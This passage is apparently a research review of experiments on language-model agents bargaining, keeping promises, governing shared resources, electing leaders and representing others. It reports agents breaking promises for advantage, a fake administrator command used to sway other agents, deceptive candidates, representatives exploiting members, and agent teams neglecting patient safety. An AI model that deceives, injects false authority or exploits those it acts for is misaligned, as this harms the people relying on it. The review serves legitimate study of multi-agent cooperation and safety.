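Ordinary language models can now play Diplomacy without the special training that Cicero needed. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave models a written description of the board and had each one play France against six copies of a small model. They then studied four models' promises in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another checked whether the model's next moves kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35 per cent, and Kimi K2 the largest, 51 per cent. The table shows the percentage of each kind of promise that the models broke.

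| Model | Not to interfere | Defence, such as non-aggression | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 19 | 60 | 66 |
| Mistral Small | 23 | 29 | 78 | 76 |
| Qwen3 | 25 | 34 | 62 | 74 |
| Kimi K2 | 30 | 49 | 62 | 72 |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this as strategy, since models keep the promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom most. Mistakes may explain part of the pattern, because a promise not to interfere requires no action, while a promise of support requires a correctly written order, which models often got wrong. The checker counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so its results don't distinguish betrayals from mistakes. The models tested are also well behind the current ones.

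Alliances may also hold a strong player back. Without negotiation, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2, a clear lead when scores were around 40. With negotiation, o3 led by only 0.65 points, a gap small enough to be chance. Since o3 kept better relations with the other players, Duffy and colleagues suspect that it was reluctant to take its allies' territory.

In another test, a model playing Turkey had a single round of negotiation to win over six hostile players, all run by Mistral Small. One tactic was sending a fake command from an administrator that the other players had to obey. It worked about as often as the best form of persuasion and improved relations more than twice as much. An AI ambassador with the same weakness might give away its group's position without any bargaining.

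### How far Diplomacy resembles relations between AI groups

Diplomacy has a single winner, so an alliance must end before any of its members can win. Two AI groups that share a data centre can both do well for years without either eliminating the other. The game therefore gives players a stronger reason to betray each other than most dealings between AI groups would. It is a better model of groups racing for control, such as the rival AIs in the AI Futures Project's scenarios, because a group that expects to win outright need not worry about retaliation. The patient contract-breaker likewise waited until its opponents were weak, when it had less reason to fear retaliation.

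In other ways, Diplomacy makes honesty easier. Every player sees every move, so the victim of a breach knows at once who did it. AI groups could break a treaty in secret, for example by training a model they had agreed not to train. Most of the DeepMind agents also shared the networks they used to predict moves and estimate chances of winning, so they could judge fairly accurately what a deal was worth to the other side. Groups built by different companies would not have this advantage. The contracts also lasted one turn and had two parties, while a treaty might have to last for years and bind many groups.

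The contract-breakers in these games also started each game with a clean record. If the same groups dealt with each other repeatedly, a group that broke an early agreement would lose later deals. Diplomacy is therefore a harsh test of whether promises hold, and seeing them kept there is more informative than seeing them broken.

### Promises in other games

A broken promise is easier to interpret in simpler games, where there is no board to master. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the rules of six one-round games, along with what each player had publicly announced it would do. The models then chose their moves in private and broke their announcements 56.6 per cent of the time. Most of the models did not mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

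This figure overstates bad faith, because the researchers wrote the announcements and tested every possible combination. In one game, everyone suffers a large loss unless somebody volunteers to take a small one. If all the players announced that they won't volunteer, a player that breaks its promise and volunteers helps everyone, including itself. Most of the broken promises served the model's own interest, but some hurt nobody.

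Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, then had models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move and then made one. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7 per cent of the time in one game and 15.3 per cent in another. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 per cent across games, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. A model's honesty in one game is therefore a poor guide to its honesty in another. In the games with the most broken promises, agents had described the breach in their private plans more than 90 per cent of the time.

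Agents sometimes broke promises in ways that helped the group. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all would be better off if everybody ordered a cheap one. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their promises about equally often. GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, and earned 2 points each. Llama agents announced expensive meals but nearly always ordered cheap ones, so they earned almost 3.

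Repeated play sometimes made agents more honest. In the diner's dilemma, all the Claude agents broke their word in the first round, but only 6 per cent did so in the second and 12 to 28 per cent after that. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 broke its word more often over time, from 10 per cent in the first round to more than 33 per cent by the fifth. When models from different companies played together, some treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Two groups of AI systems could therefore sign the same treaty and disagree from the start about whether it was binding.

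### Does cheap talk help?

Exchanging messages usually improves results, even though promises are often empty. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models played four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. With messages, they also cooperated more and earned between 0.4 and 1.0 points more per round, in games that paid from 0 to 5. The effect went the other way in five of 96 combinations of model, game and story, all with stories about social life or teams.

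Much of this improvement probably came from correcting a quirk of small models. One of the games gives each player a reason to cooperate whatever the other does. Yet in 591 of 600 games without messages, both Qwen agents changed their move every round. Unrelated text steadied the choices of another model, Falcon, about as much as its partner's real message did. The real message helped Qwen more than unrelated text did. Lorè and colleagues did not test larger models, which may not have this problem.

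*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a game closer to relations between rival states. In each period, each agent either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The outcomes rank as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting. Each of four models played 20 games under every condition.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
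|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages, length unknown | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, no messages | 81.3% |
| Two agents told that there are exactly 10 periods | 100% |

Nearly all the wars in the first two conditions began in the first period, but agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on. Most of the drop from 65 to 42.5 per cent therefore cannot have come from anything the rivals said. The models seem to have been more willing to wait because they knew they would be able to talk. If so, a promise to hold talks might prevent some conflicts between AI groups before the talks begin.

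The last row suggests a risk of treaties with an expiry date. An agent that knows which period is last has no reason to hold back from attacking in that period. Its rival expects this and has a reason to attack one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. In practice, the agents kept the peace for an average of 1.7 periods. Chupilkin does not claim that the results apply to human governments, and the agents could negotiate only over the attack itself.

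### Plans that fail without bad faith

Some agreements fail even when both sides want them to succeed. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents drew on a shared stock of resources, such as wood and stone, to complete private projects. Each could send up to five messages before both submitted their purchases. If their combined requests exceeded the supply of any resource, neither earned anything. Pairs drawn from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds.

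Talking helped most when the agents' goals conflicted, raising their joint earnings from 18 to 63 per cent of the best possible result. When their goals were fully compatible, earnings rose from 57 to 87 per cent. Every model could find the best plan alone when it had all the information, so the remaining gap came from difficulty working together.

The agents asked for too much in 15.7 per cent of rounds. A language model reviewed the transcripts and found that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 41.7 per cent of these cases. Sometimes the agent that had proposed a division worked out its purchases from scratch without referring to its proposal, which looks like forgetting. In other cases, the proposer switched to a plan that would earn it more, which looks like cheating. The other agent cannot tell the difference because it sees only the purchases, and Yao and colleagues say that separating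 the two needs further work.

When Yao and colleagues showed a pair of models each other's projects in advance, misunderstandings about the partner's situation fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent of rounds, and joint earnings rose from 80 to 85 per cent of the best possible. But the agents abandoned agreements almost as often as before, in 13.8 per cent of rounds, down from 14.8. They also became more likely to repeat a poor division that they could have improved. A written list of commitments that each agent must check before it acts might help more. It would also make sanctions fairer, because a punishment that lasts for the rest of the game, like the one in the DeepMind experiment, is harsh if the agent only forgot its commitment.

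Agents can also keep an agreement and still get little from it. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six simulated countries bargain over tariffs and shares of one another's imports for five years. A program checks the terms that both sides sign and carries them out, so countries cannot simply break them. But an exporter can promise more than it can produce. If its capacity is 100 units and it has promised 80 to one country and 60 to another of equal priority, the two countries receive about 57 and 43 units. A deal also affects countries that did not sign it, because a larger share for one supplier leaves less for the others.

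GPT-4o mini agents instructed to reason step by step reached agreement 75 per cent of the time, but met only 43.6 per cent of their trade targets. Kong and colleagues also built an agent that remembered how earlier deals had turned out and adjusted its estimate of each partner's reliability. It reached agreement 85 per cent of the time and met 71.3 per cent of its targets. Over 20 consecutive games, its economic health score rose from 58 to 73 out of 100, while a version that forgot everything between games reached 65. Kong and colleagues designed both the test and the agent, which may favour the agent, and they warn that different weights in the score could change the ranking.

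## Experiments on self-government within a group

Members of an AI group often share a resource that has to last, such as a computing budget, and must decide together how to use it. Most experiments on this problem simulate fishing from a shared lake, a scenario from the GovSim simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, five agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. If each takes 15, the 25 tons left grow back only to 50, and the next month the agents can safely take only 5 tons each. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish die out.

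Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this game and two equivalent ones, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. GPT-4o did best, but kept the resource going for 12 months in only 53 per cent of runs. Most of the others exhausted it within about two months. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Adding a sentence about what would happen if everyone took too much also helped. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), this sentence appealed to the agents' sense of fairness but also gave them the exact amount above which the stock would shrink, so they did not have to calculate it.

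GovSim had no government, and its agents could agree on a norm but could not fine or expel anyone who ignored it. Piatti and colleagues tested such a norm by letting four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months and then adding a fifth that was instructed to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, and the others then persuaded it to take less.

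### Appointed and elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added leaders to GovSim. Most groups had eight agents, four of which stood for election. Each candidate had an assigned character. An altruistic candidate put the group's catch ahead of its own, a prosocial one aimed for a good result for the group, an individualistic one cared about its own catch, and a competitive one also wanted the others to do badly.

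In each of six rounds, the candidates published plans and the other four agents voted. The candidate with the most votes became leader. Everyone then fished in private. Only the leader saw the full figures, and it reported them to the group before a discussion. The leader could not limit anyone's catch. A representative with the power to decide for others could exploit them in ways that this leader could not.

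Across three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more fish in total than groups without leaders, and survived 128.6 per cent longer. They caught 16.7 per cent more than groups whose leader the researchers had appointed for the whole game, and survived 35 per cent longer. The table shows results for GPT-4o agents that the researchers had told to be honest.

| Leadership | Total catch | Rounds survived, out of 6 | Groups that lasted all 6 |
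|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Appointed, average of all four characters | 167 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Elected, average of three mixes of candidates | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Appointed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Appointed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |

The best appointed leader did better than the elected ones, but elections protected the group from the worst leader. Voters strongly preferred altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive candidates often got no votes. This protection was weaker when candidates could lie. With GPT-4o and mostly self-interested candidates, half the groups survived when the prompts called for honesty, but only one in ten survived when they allowed deception.

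Some of the gain over leaderless groups may not come from elections. The leaderless groups had only ordinary agents, while every group with elections included at least one candidate assigned a character who cares about the group. Those candidates took small catches whether or not they won. A fairer comparison would put the same eight characters in a group that holds no vote.

### Choosing an institution with sanctions

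In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose in each of 15 rounds between an institution whose members could punish and reward one another and one without sanctions. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in its institution's common pot. The pot grew by 60 per cent, and all members shared it equally. In the institution with sanctions, members also got 20 tokens to spend on one another. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

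Suppose all seven agents join the institution with sanctions. A member gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes, so keeping all 20 makes it about 15.4 tokens better off. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, it loses 18 tokens and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. But each agent would prefer to leave the punishing to the others, so enforcing contributions is a social dilemma too.

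Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues took the design from a 2006 experiment with people, which allows a comparison.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the institution with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
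| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The models that reason at length before answering contributed less. In one round, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. It also tended to avoid the institution that could have made others contribute. o3-mini always joined that institution but still contributed only about half its tokens.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some results come from a single run. Newer models in CoopEval also defected almost every time without a mechanism to prevent it, but most cooperated once they had contracts. Models that follow incentives closely probably need good institutions more than other models do, and a group probably cannot count on them to choose those institutions.

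Unlike people, who mostly punished other members, every model mostly rewarded them. A reward only moves a token from one member to another, so it helps the group only if it leads members to contribute more later. The groups that cooperated best had no free-riders, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether their members would spend tokens to punish one.

### Charters and debates

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) varied the constitution and the way members debated in a simulated state of 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a news outlet and a mediator. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, with elaborate characters that included past traumas and hidden agendas. Over ten legislative sessions they faced a 40 per cent budget shortfall, then a water shortage with rumours that a council member was diverting supplies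 to allies.

The minimal charter had few rules, and they were weakly enforced. The stronger charter added principles to the prompts of the legislators and the prime minister, such as putting public welfare first and letting minorities take part. Debate was either free or led by the mediator, which looked for points of agreement and proposed compromises. To measure attempts to hold on to power, Srinivasan and Patapati used software that searched speeches, bills and news reports for language such as a call to ban the minority party from a debate.

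| Charter and debate | Power-seeking score | Policies enacted | Change in citizens' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 | −0.21 |
| Stronger charter, free debate | 0.92 | 6 | +0.05 |
| Stronger charter, mediated debate | 0.45 | 9 | +0.18 |

The score depends on what the agents wrote, and the stronger charter was part of their writing instructions. An agent told to include minorities will propose banning them less often, even if it would still exclude them given the chance. The fall from 0.92 to 0.45 is more informative because the charter stayed the same and only the debate changed. But a mediator also adds calm language, and Srinivasan and Patapati ran only a few simulations of each kind. They varied the electoral system too, but all three set-ups in the table use first-past-the-post voting, so these results do not show whether proportional representation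 would do better.

In *On the Democratic Society of LLM Agents* (2025), agents with personalities, emotions and memories needed to build a dam together against a coming flood that threatened them all. Discussing the problem, proposing policies and voting on them significantly changed how willing the agents were to cooperate. Willingness is a weaker measure of cooperation than a finished dam, though, because an agent can favour a policy and then leave the work to others.

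In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents proposed rules for legal dilemmas about AI, argued for them and voted, earning ten points for a winning proposal. No program put the rules into effect, so a rule could win on its wording alone. Agents were more likely to vote for their own proposals when the whole group ran on the same model. Llama 2 agents did so 87 per cent of the time among copies, while no model did so more than 44 per cent of the time in mixed groups. A group of copies may therefore need a rule against voting for one's own proposal.

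### Laws that the agents write and the program carries out

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the fishery in which laws take effect. Each of five agents needs 7 fish per round for 12 rounds. An agent that catches less can draw on its savings, but if they run out, it starves and leaves the game for good.

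After fishing and discussion, any agent may propose a law, written as a short computer program. A law can do the following:

- cap the catch of any agent, and set the share of any excess that an offender must give up
- move fish between agents' accounts and a common treasury
- limit the number of members, or remove a member permanently

The game first runs the law on a copy of the world. It rejects a law that creates fish from nothing, leaves an agent unable to reach 7 fish or removes everyone. The law's author then gets two chances to fix it. The agents vote on a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, including the names of any members it would remove. If a majority approves, the law runs every round until the agents repeal it.

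Rehm ran eight models five times each under three levels of scarcity. A community counted as surviving intact if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. Exile did not count as starvation, so a community could exile most of its members and still count as intact.

| Condition | Safe catch per round (need: 35) | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
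| Decline to a level with no slack | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Decline to fatal scarcity | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The second column shows the catches the lake can support after its decline. In the middle condition, the extra fish from the early rounds would be just enough to make up the difference if the agents saved them.

Under abundance, self-government raised intact survival by 22.5 percentage points. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.21). The number of intact communities rose from zero to four out of five runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, but fell from three to one with Mistral Small 4.

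Under fatal scarcity, the lake's harvest could not sustain five agents. They had no outside reserve, so the group could survive only with fewer members. Agents often proposed exile but almost always voted it down. Across all three conditions, caps on catches made up 47 per cent of proposals and passed 35 per cent of the time. Laws that would immediately exile a named member made up 17 per cent and passed 1.6 per cent of the time.

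Almost all exile laws removed members by a general rule, such as exiling whoever had caught too little, so authors often learned whom their law would remove only when they saw the test results. In the runs under fatal scarcity without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own exile law 66 per cent of the time when it would remove only others, and 19 per cent when it would remove the authors themselves.

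One community out of 40 survived fatal scarcity intact, by passing a law that exiled four of its five members. The law's author was among the four, three of whom had voted for it. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code favoured the agents that had been in the game for the shortest time. All five had probably been there equally long, in which case the agent that remained was the first on a list.

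Rehm then changed the conditions to find out what was missing.

| Change under fatal scarcity | Intact communities |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Agents reason at length before proposing and voting | 27.5% |
| One agent can pass laws without a vote | 15.0% |
| The treasury starts with 100 fish | 27.5% |

Groups succeeded 11 times with reasoning and 11 times with a treasury. All the successes with reasoning involved exile, while 10 of those with a treasury kept all five members. Reasoning also raised the share of all laws that passed from 24 to 62 per cent. In the game with a common pot, by contrast, reasoning was associated with free-riding. Thinking longer may hurt a group when it reveals a way to profit at others' expense, and help when the whole group is about to fail. Groups with a dictator did worse than those with reasoning or a treasury, partly because the dictator enacted only about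 3.3 laws per game, compared with 10.6 with reasoning.

### What voters see on the ballot

Some exile laws passed, often because they would remove someone only in a future crisis, so the test results showed no exile and the ballot named no victim. Rehm isolated this effect with a law from one of the games, which removed any agent unable to feed itself once the stock fell below a threshold. Voters approved the law 8 per cent of the time when the threshold was high enough for it to take effect at once and the ballot named the victim, and 55 per cent of the time when the threshold was low and the law would act later.

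In two-thirds of the votes on the delayed version, the voter mentioned the exile in its explanation, so voters were not simply overlooking it. Showing voters the full code did not close the gap. Adding a true statement of who would later be exiled reduced approval to 33 per cent, mostly because voters opposed laws that would exile them.

A short note before the ballot could also change the result. Rehm described a lake with a fixed capacity of 56 fish, which could supply at most 364 fish over 12 rounds, enough for four agents (336) but not five (420). Without a note, agents accepted their own exile in 34 per cent of votes. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and a note telling them to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The duty note also praised exile and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit.

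Voters were more concerned about procedure than about harm. A note that exile required a proven violation and a prior warning cut approval of exiling another agent by 28 points, while a note that the exiled agent would die cut it by 10. Agents reported an ethical concern in more than 90 per cent of votes under every note, whichever way they voted.

This gives whoever writes the ballots in an AI group a great deal of power. An agent that wanted to remove a rival could propose a rule that applies only in an emergency, then cause the emergency. A constitution could guard against this by requiring the ballot to name everyone a law might affect under several possible futures, since a program can run the law on each of them. That would not have saved Rehm's starving communities, because it would have made delayed exile laws harder to pass, and voters mostly rejected immediate ones whether or not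 the ballot named anyone. In a follow-up test, they approved immediate exile 15 per cent of the time when the ballot gave only the number of agents to be removed, and 9 per cent when it named the victim. Twelve rounds are also too few to test whether a constitution lasts. That requires long-running simulations such as Emergence World.

### Teams that share one goal

Agents on a software team can neglect the common good even though they all work towards one result and, unlike agents that fish for themselves, have no obvious reason to neglect it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares one Claude agent with a team of nine on the same task. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers.

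In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which to sacrifice. In another task, they built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation but attract many views, and the most popular false articles would bring those views.

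Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. Software from teams of Claude Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software from the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A test of one agent, or of a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

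Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts to find out why. Each programmer tended to keep to its own part. Teams of Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis software, to notice that it harmed patients and to fix the harm when they noticed it. These three differences accounted statistically for 84 per cent of the safety gap on that task across the five models. On the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Psychologists call this kind of group failure diffusion of responsibility, after experiments in which bystanders failed to help because others were present.

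The researchers tried several remedies. Group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was not reliable. Having agents review each other's work was not reliable either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked much better. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work gave a smaller and less consistent gain. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy, although on the news task it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

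Teams with a lead tested more and fixed more. Teams with only a specification did not, but they seemed to make more cautious choices in their own parts of the work. An AI group may therefore need a leader even if it has a good constitution and its members want the same thing. All the teams consisted of Claude models, so the results may differ for other companies' models or for mixed teams.

### Do agents reason about institutions or repeat what people have written?

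Language models learn from human writing, which often discusses fishing quotas, elections and constitutions. An agent that proposes a quota may have worked out that the lake needs one, or may be producing what usually comes next in a text about overfishing. Hota and Jokinen warn that apparent legal reasoning in these models often reflects patterns in their training data.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether agents reason about the rules they make and accept. In Rehm's votes, a few sentences could move agents from near-unanimous acceptance of their own exile to almost none, which looks more like following a cue than holding a view about exile. The law that promised a lottery but contained none also suggests that its author borrowed the language of fairness without working out what the code would do. On the other hand, agents did respond to whether exile was needed. Without a note,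 they accepted their own exile 4 per cent of the time when the lake could feed everyone and 34 per cent when it could not. The appeal to duty had almost no effect when exile would save nobody.

The models did not simply copy people's behaviour in the game with sanctions either, since they rewarded where people punished. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the numbers and the story for two of the models, the pattern of cooperation or free-riding mostly stayed the same. This rules out a reaction to one particular wording, but a habit learned from many texts could survive such changes.

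A more telling test would keep the fishing story but change the rules so that a cap on catches does harm. For example, the fish in a lake might spread disease when crowded, so that most of them die unless the agents catch at least 60 tons a month. An agent that repeats advice about overfishing would still propose a cap, whereas one that reasons from the rules would propose a minimum. Researchers could also have agents predict what a law will do over the next five rounds, before the program runs them, and score the predictions. To find out whether voters consider candidates' records, researchers could give all the candidates the same speech and vary only their past catches.

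For many purposes, it makes no difference whether agents copy a rule from a textbook or work it out themselves, because a fishing quota protects the fish equally well either way. It matters when an AI group faces a problem that human institutions never had to solve. One vote per member is a sensible rule among people, but it fails if a member can make many copies of itself before an election. None of these experiments allowed agents to copy themselves.

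## Representatives and those they act for

A representative that decides for its members can do more for them than the elected leaders in the fishing experiments could, but it can also profit at their expense. The members' main protection is that they can leave. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculated when the threat of leaving keeps a representative honest, then had language models form their own constituencies.

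### How large a constituency can be

Every agent in the model pays a fixed cost, for example for a licence or equipment. An agent on its own pays 1 point per round. A constituency of *m* agents, including the representative, splits that point equally, so each pays 1/*m*. Members other than the representative also lose 0.6 points per round by giving up control. The representative can exploit any of them, which transfers 0.4 points per round from that member to the representative. Members can leave only at the end of a five-round epoch. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.99.

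Joining is worthwhile if the saving on the fixed cost, 1 − 1/*m*, is at least the 0.6 points that control is worth. This requires *m* to be at least 2.5, so at least three agents are needed.

Suppose a representative exploits one member for a whole epoch. It can expect to gain 0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) = 1.96 points, slightly less than 5 × 0.4 because the game might end early. The member then leaves, and the representative's share of the fixed cost rises from 1/*m* to 1/(*m* − 1), an increase of 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) per round. At the start of the epoch, the expected number of rounds after the fifth is 95.1, so the representative can expect to lose 95.1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) points from the departure.

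| Size of constituency | Member's cost per round (1 if alone) | Representative's gain from exploiting one member | Representative's loss when that member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

A representative gains from exploiting a member only if its constituency has eight or more members. The incentive is no stronger for exploiting several at once, because each additional member who leaves raises the representative's costs by more than the last. Members of larger constituencies bear lower costs, but each one matters less to the representative.

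Constituencies of three to seven agents are therefore worth joining and small enough for the threat of leaving to work. At that size, 30 agents need between five and ten representatives, since 30/7 is about 4.3 and 30/3 is 10. Any arrangement that keeps all 30 in such constituencies has to be polycentric.

To state these limits generally, let *κ* be the fixed cost, *ℓ* the value of control, *d* the gain from exploitation, *δ* the probability that the game continues, *L* the number of rounds in an epoch, and *α* the probability that an exploited member notices and leaves. Joining is worthwhile if *m* ≥ *κ*/(*κ* − *ℓ*). The threat of leaving works if *m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ*ᴸ/(*d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)), where the right side is 48.5 with the numbers above.

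| Change to the numbers | Smallest size worth joining | Largest size at which the threat of leaving works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 |
| Members can leave after every round | 3 | 16 |
| Members must stay for 20 rounds | 3 | 3 |
| An exploited member leaves only half the time | 3 | 5 |
| Exploitation gains 1 point per round, not 0.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Control is worth 0.9 points, not 0.6 | 10 | 7 |

In the last row, no constituency is both worth joining and safe from exploitation.

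The threat of leaving is much weaker if newcomers replace the members who leave. If a newcomer fills the gap after one epoch, the representative loses 0.11 points instead of 2.26 when a member leaves a constituency of seven. Exploiting members then benefits the representative in every constituency of three or more, so the threat of leaving cannot restrain representatives in any constituency worth joining.

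Members could also threaten to leave together, which can restrain a representative that has nothing to fear from a single departure. A representative that exploited all 29 other members of a constituency of 30 would gain about 57 points in one epoch. If they all left for good, it would have to cover the whole fixed cost itself and would lose about 92. To organise a joint walkout, the members would have to know how the representative treats the others, and all of them would have to be unwilling to go back.

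### Thirty agents choose representatives

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations of this game, each with 30 agents and 20 epochs. All the agents ran on GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, and had instructions to maximise their own points. Five simulations began with one representative for all 30 agents, and the other five with every agent independent. At the end of each epoch, exploited members had to leave. Representatives could then step down, other members could leave, and free agents could volunteer to represent others or choose a constituency to join.

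The researchers called an epoch polycentric if at least two constituencies had between three and seven agents. They measured gains against what the agents would have earned by staying independent.

| Starting point | Polycentric epochs | Share of members' rounds with exploitation, after the first epoch | Representatives' share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One representative for all 30 | 55 of 100 | 52.9% | 104.4% |
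| All agents independent | 62 of 100 | 42.2% | 91.9% |

Representatives took 104.4 per cent of what sharing costs had saved, so their members ended up worse off than they would have been on their own. An exploited member always does worse than an independent agent, since it loses 0.6 points of control and 0.4 points to the representative and still bears its share of the fixed cost. However, members gained a little in all five simulations that began with independent agents, so it may help to avoid starting with a single powerful representative.

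Of the 200 epochs, 117 were polycentric, but no arrangement lasted. Agents moved towards larger constituencies because these cost less. Representatives then exploited their members, the victims left, and new constituencies formed. The count of 117 also overstates how well the arrangement worked, because an epoch counted as polycentric if it had two constituencies of the right size, whatever the remaining agents did. Agents spent only 25 to 29 per cent of their time in constituencies of three to seven members.

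Two rules made exploitation easier. Agents that had left a constituency often got the chance to rejoin, and some representatives explicitly counted on this when deciding whether to exploit members. Agents also could not see how a representative had treated others, so representatives could exploit members without deterring newcomers. A public record of that treatment might have helped, although reputation was the least effective aid to cooperation in CoopEval.

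The researchers also asked GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, what it would do in each situation that Luna agents had faced. Both models nearly always volunteered to be representatives, Luna in 96.5 per cent of 4,551 cases and Sol in 99.2 per cent. But in 1,988 situations where a representative could exploit additional members, Sol did so 41.8 per cent of the time and Luna 31.8 per cent. The gap was similar in constituencies of three to seven, where in theory a representative should not gain from exploitation. There, the rates were 31.5 per cent for Sol and 20.8 per cent for Luna.

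In 440 of these situations, Sol chose exploitation and Luna did not. Software that sorted their written explanations by theme found that Luna mostly mentioned the higher costs that follow when members leave. Sol mostly expected others to replace those who left, or the same members to return. Many did return in the simulations, so Sol may simply have understood the game better. A more capable representative could therefore be less trustworthy if its instructions tell it to look after itself. The explanations may not reveal what caused the choices, and nobody ran a whole society of Sol agents. The simulations also do not show how either model would act if instructed to serve its members.

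### Being seen as AI

An AI agent that represents a person may get worse terms simply because the other side knows it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this with 2,234 participants. In each of ten rounds, three players had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people played every position, so differences in skill between people and machines cannot explain the results.

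In groups that included both players labelled AI and players labelled human, those labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less per round, £0.73 compared with £0.88. They were part of the final deal in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for players labelled human. About 71 per cent of the gap in earnings came from getting less in the deals they joined. The gap persisted even when all three players agreed, so a rule that guarantees an AI representative a seat in the negotiation would not guarantee it an equal share.

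Some participants read that the AI acted on its own, and others read that it acted for a human. The gap was £0.160 per round in the first case and £0.148 in the second. This difference could easily be chance, although Godazgar and colleagues could not quite rule out a modest benefit from acting for a human. Players may have offered an AI less because they expected it to accept less, or because they cared less about being fair to it, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. All the participants came from one online sample in the United States.

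### Control and results

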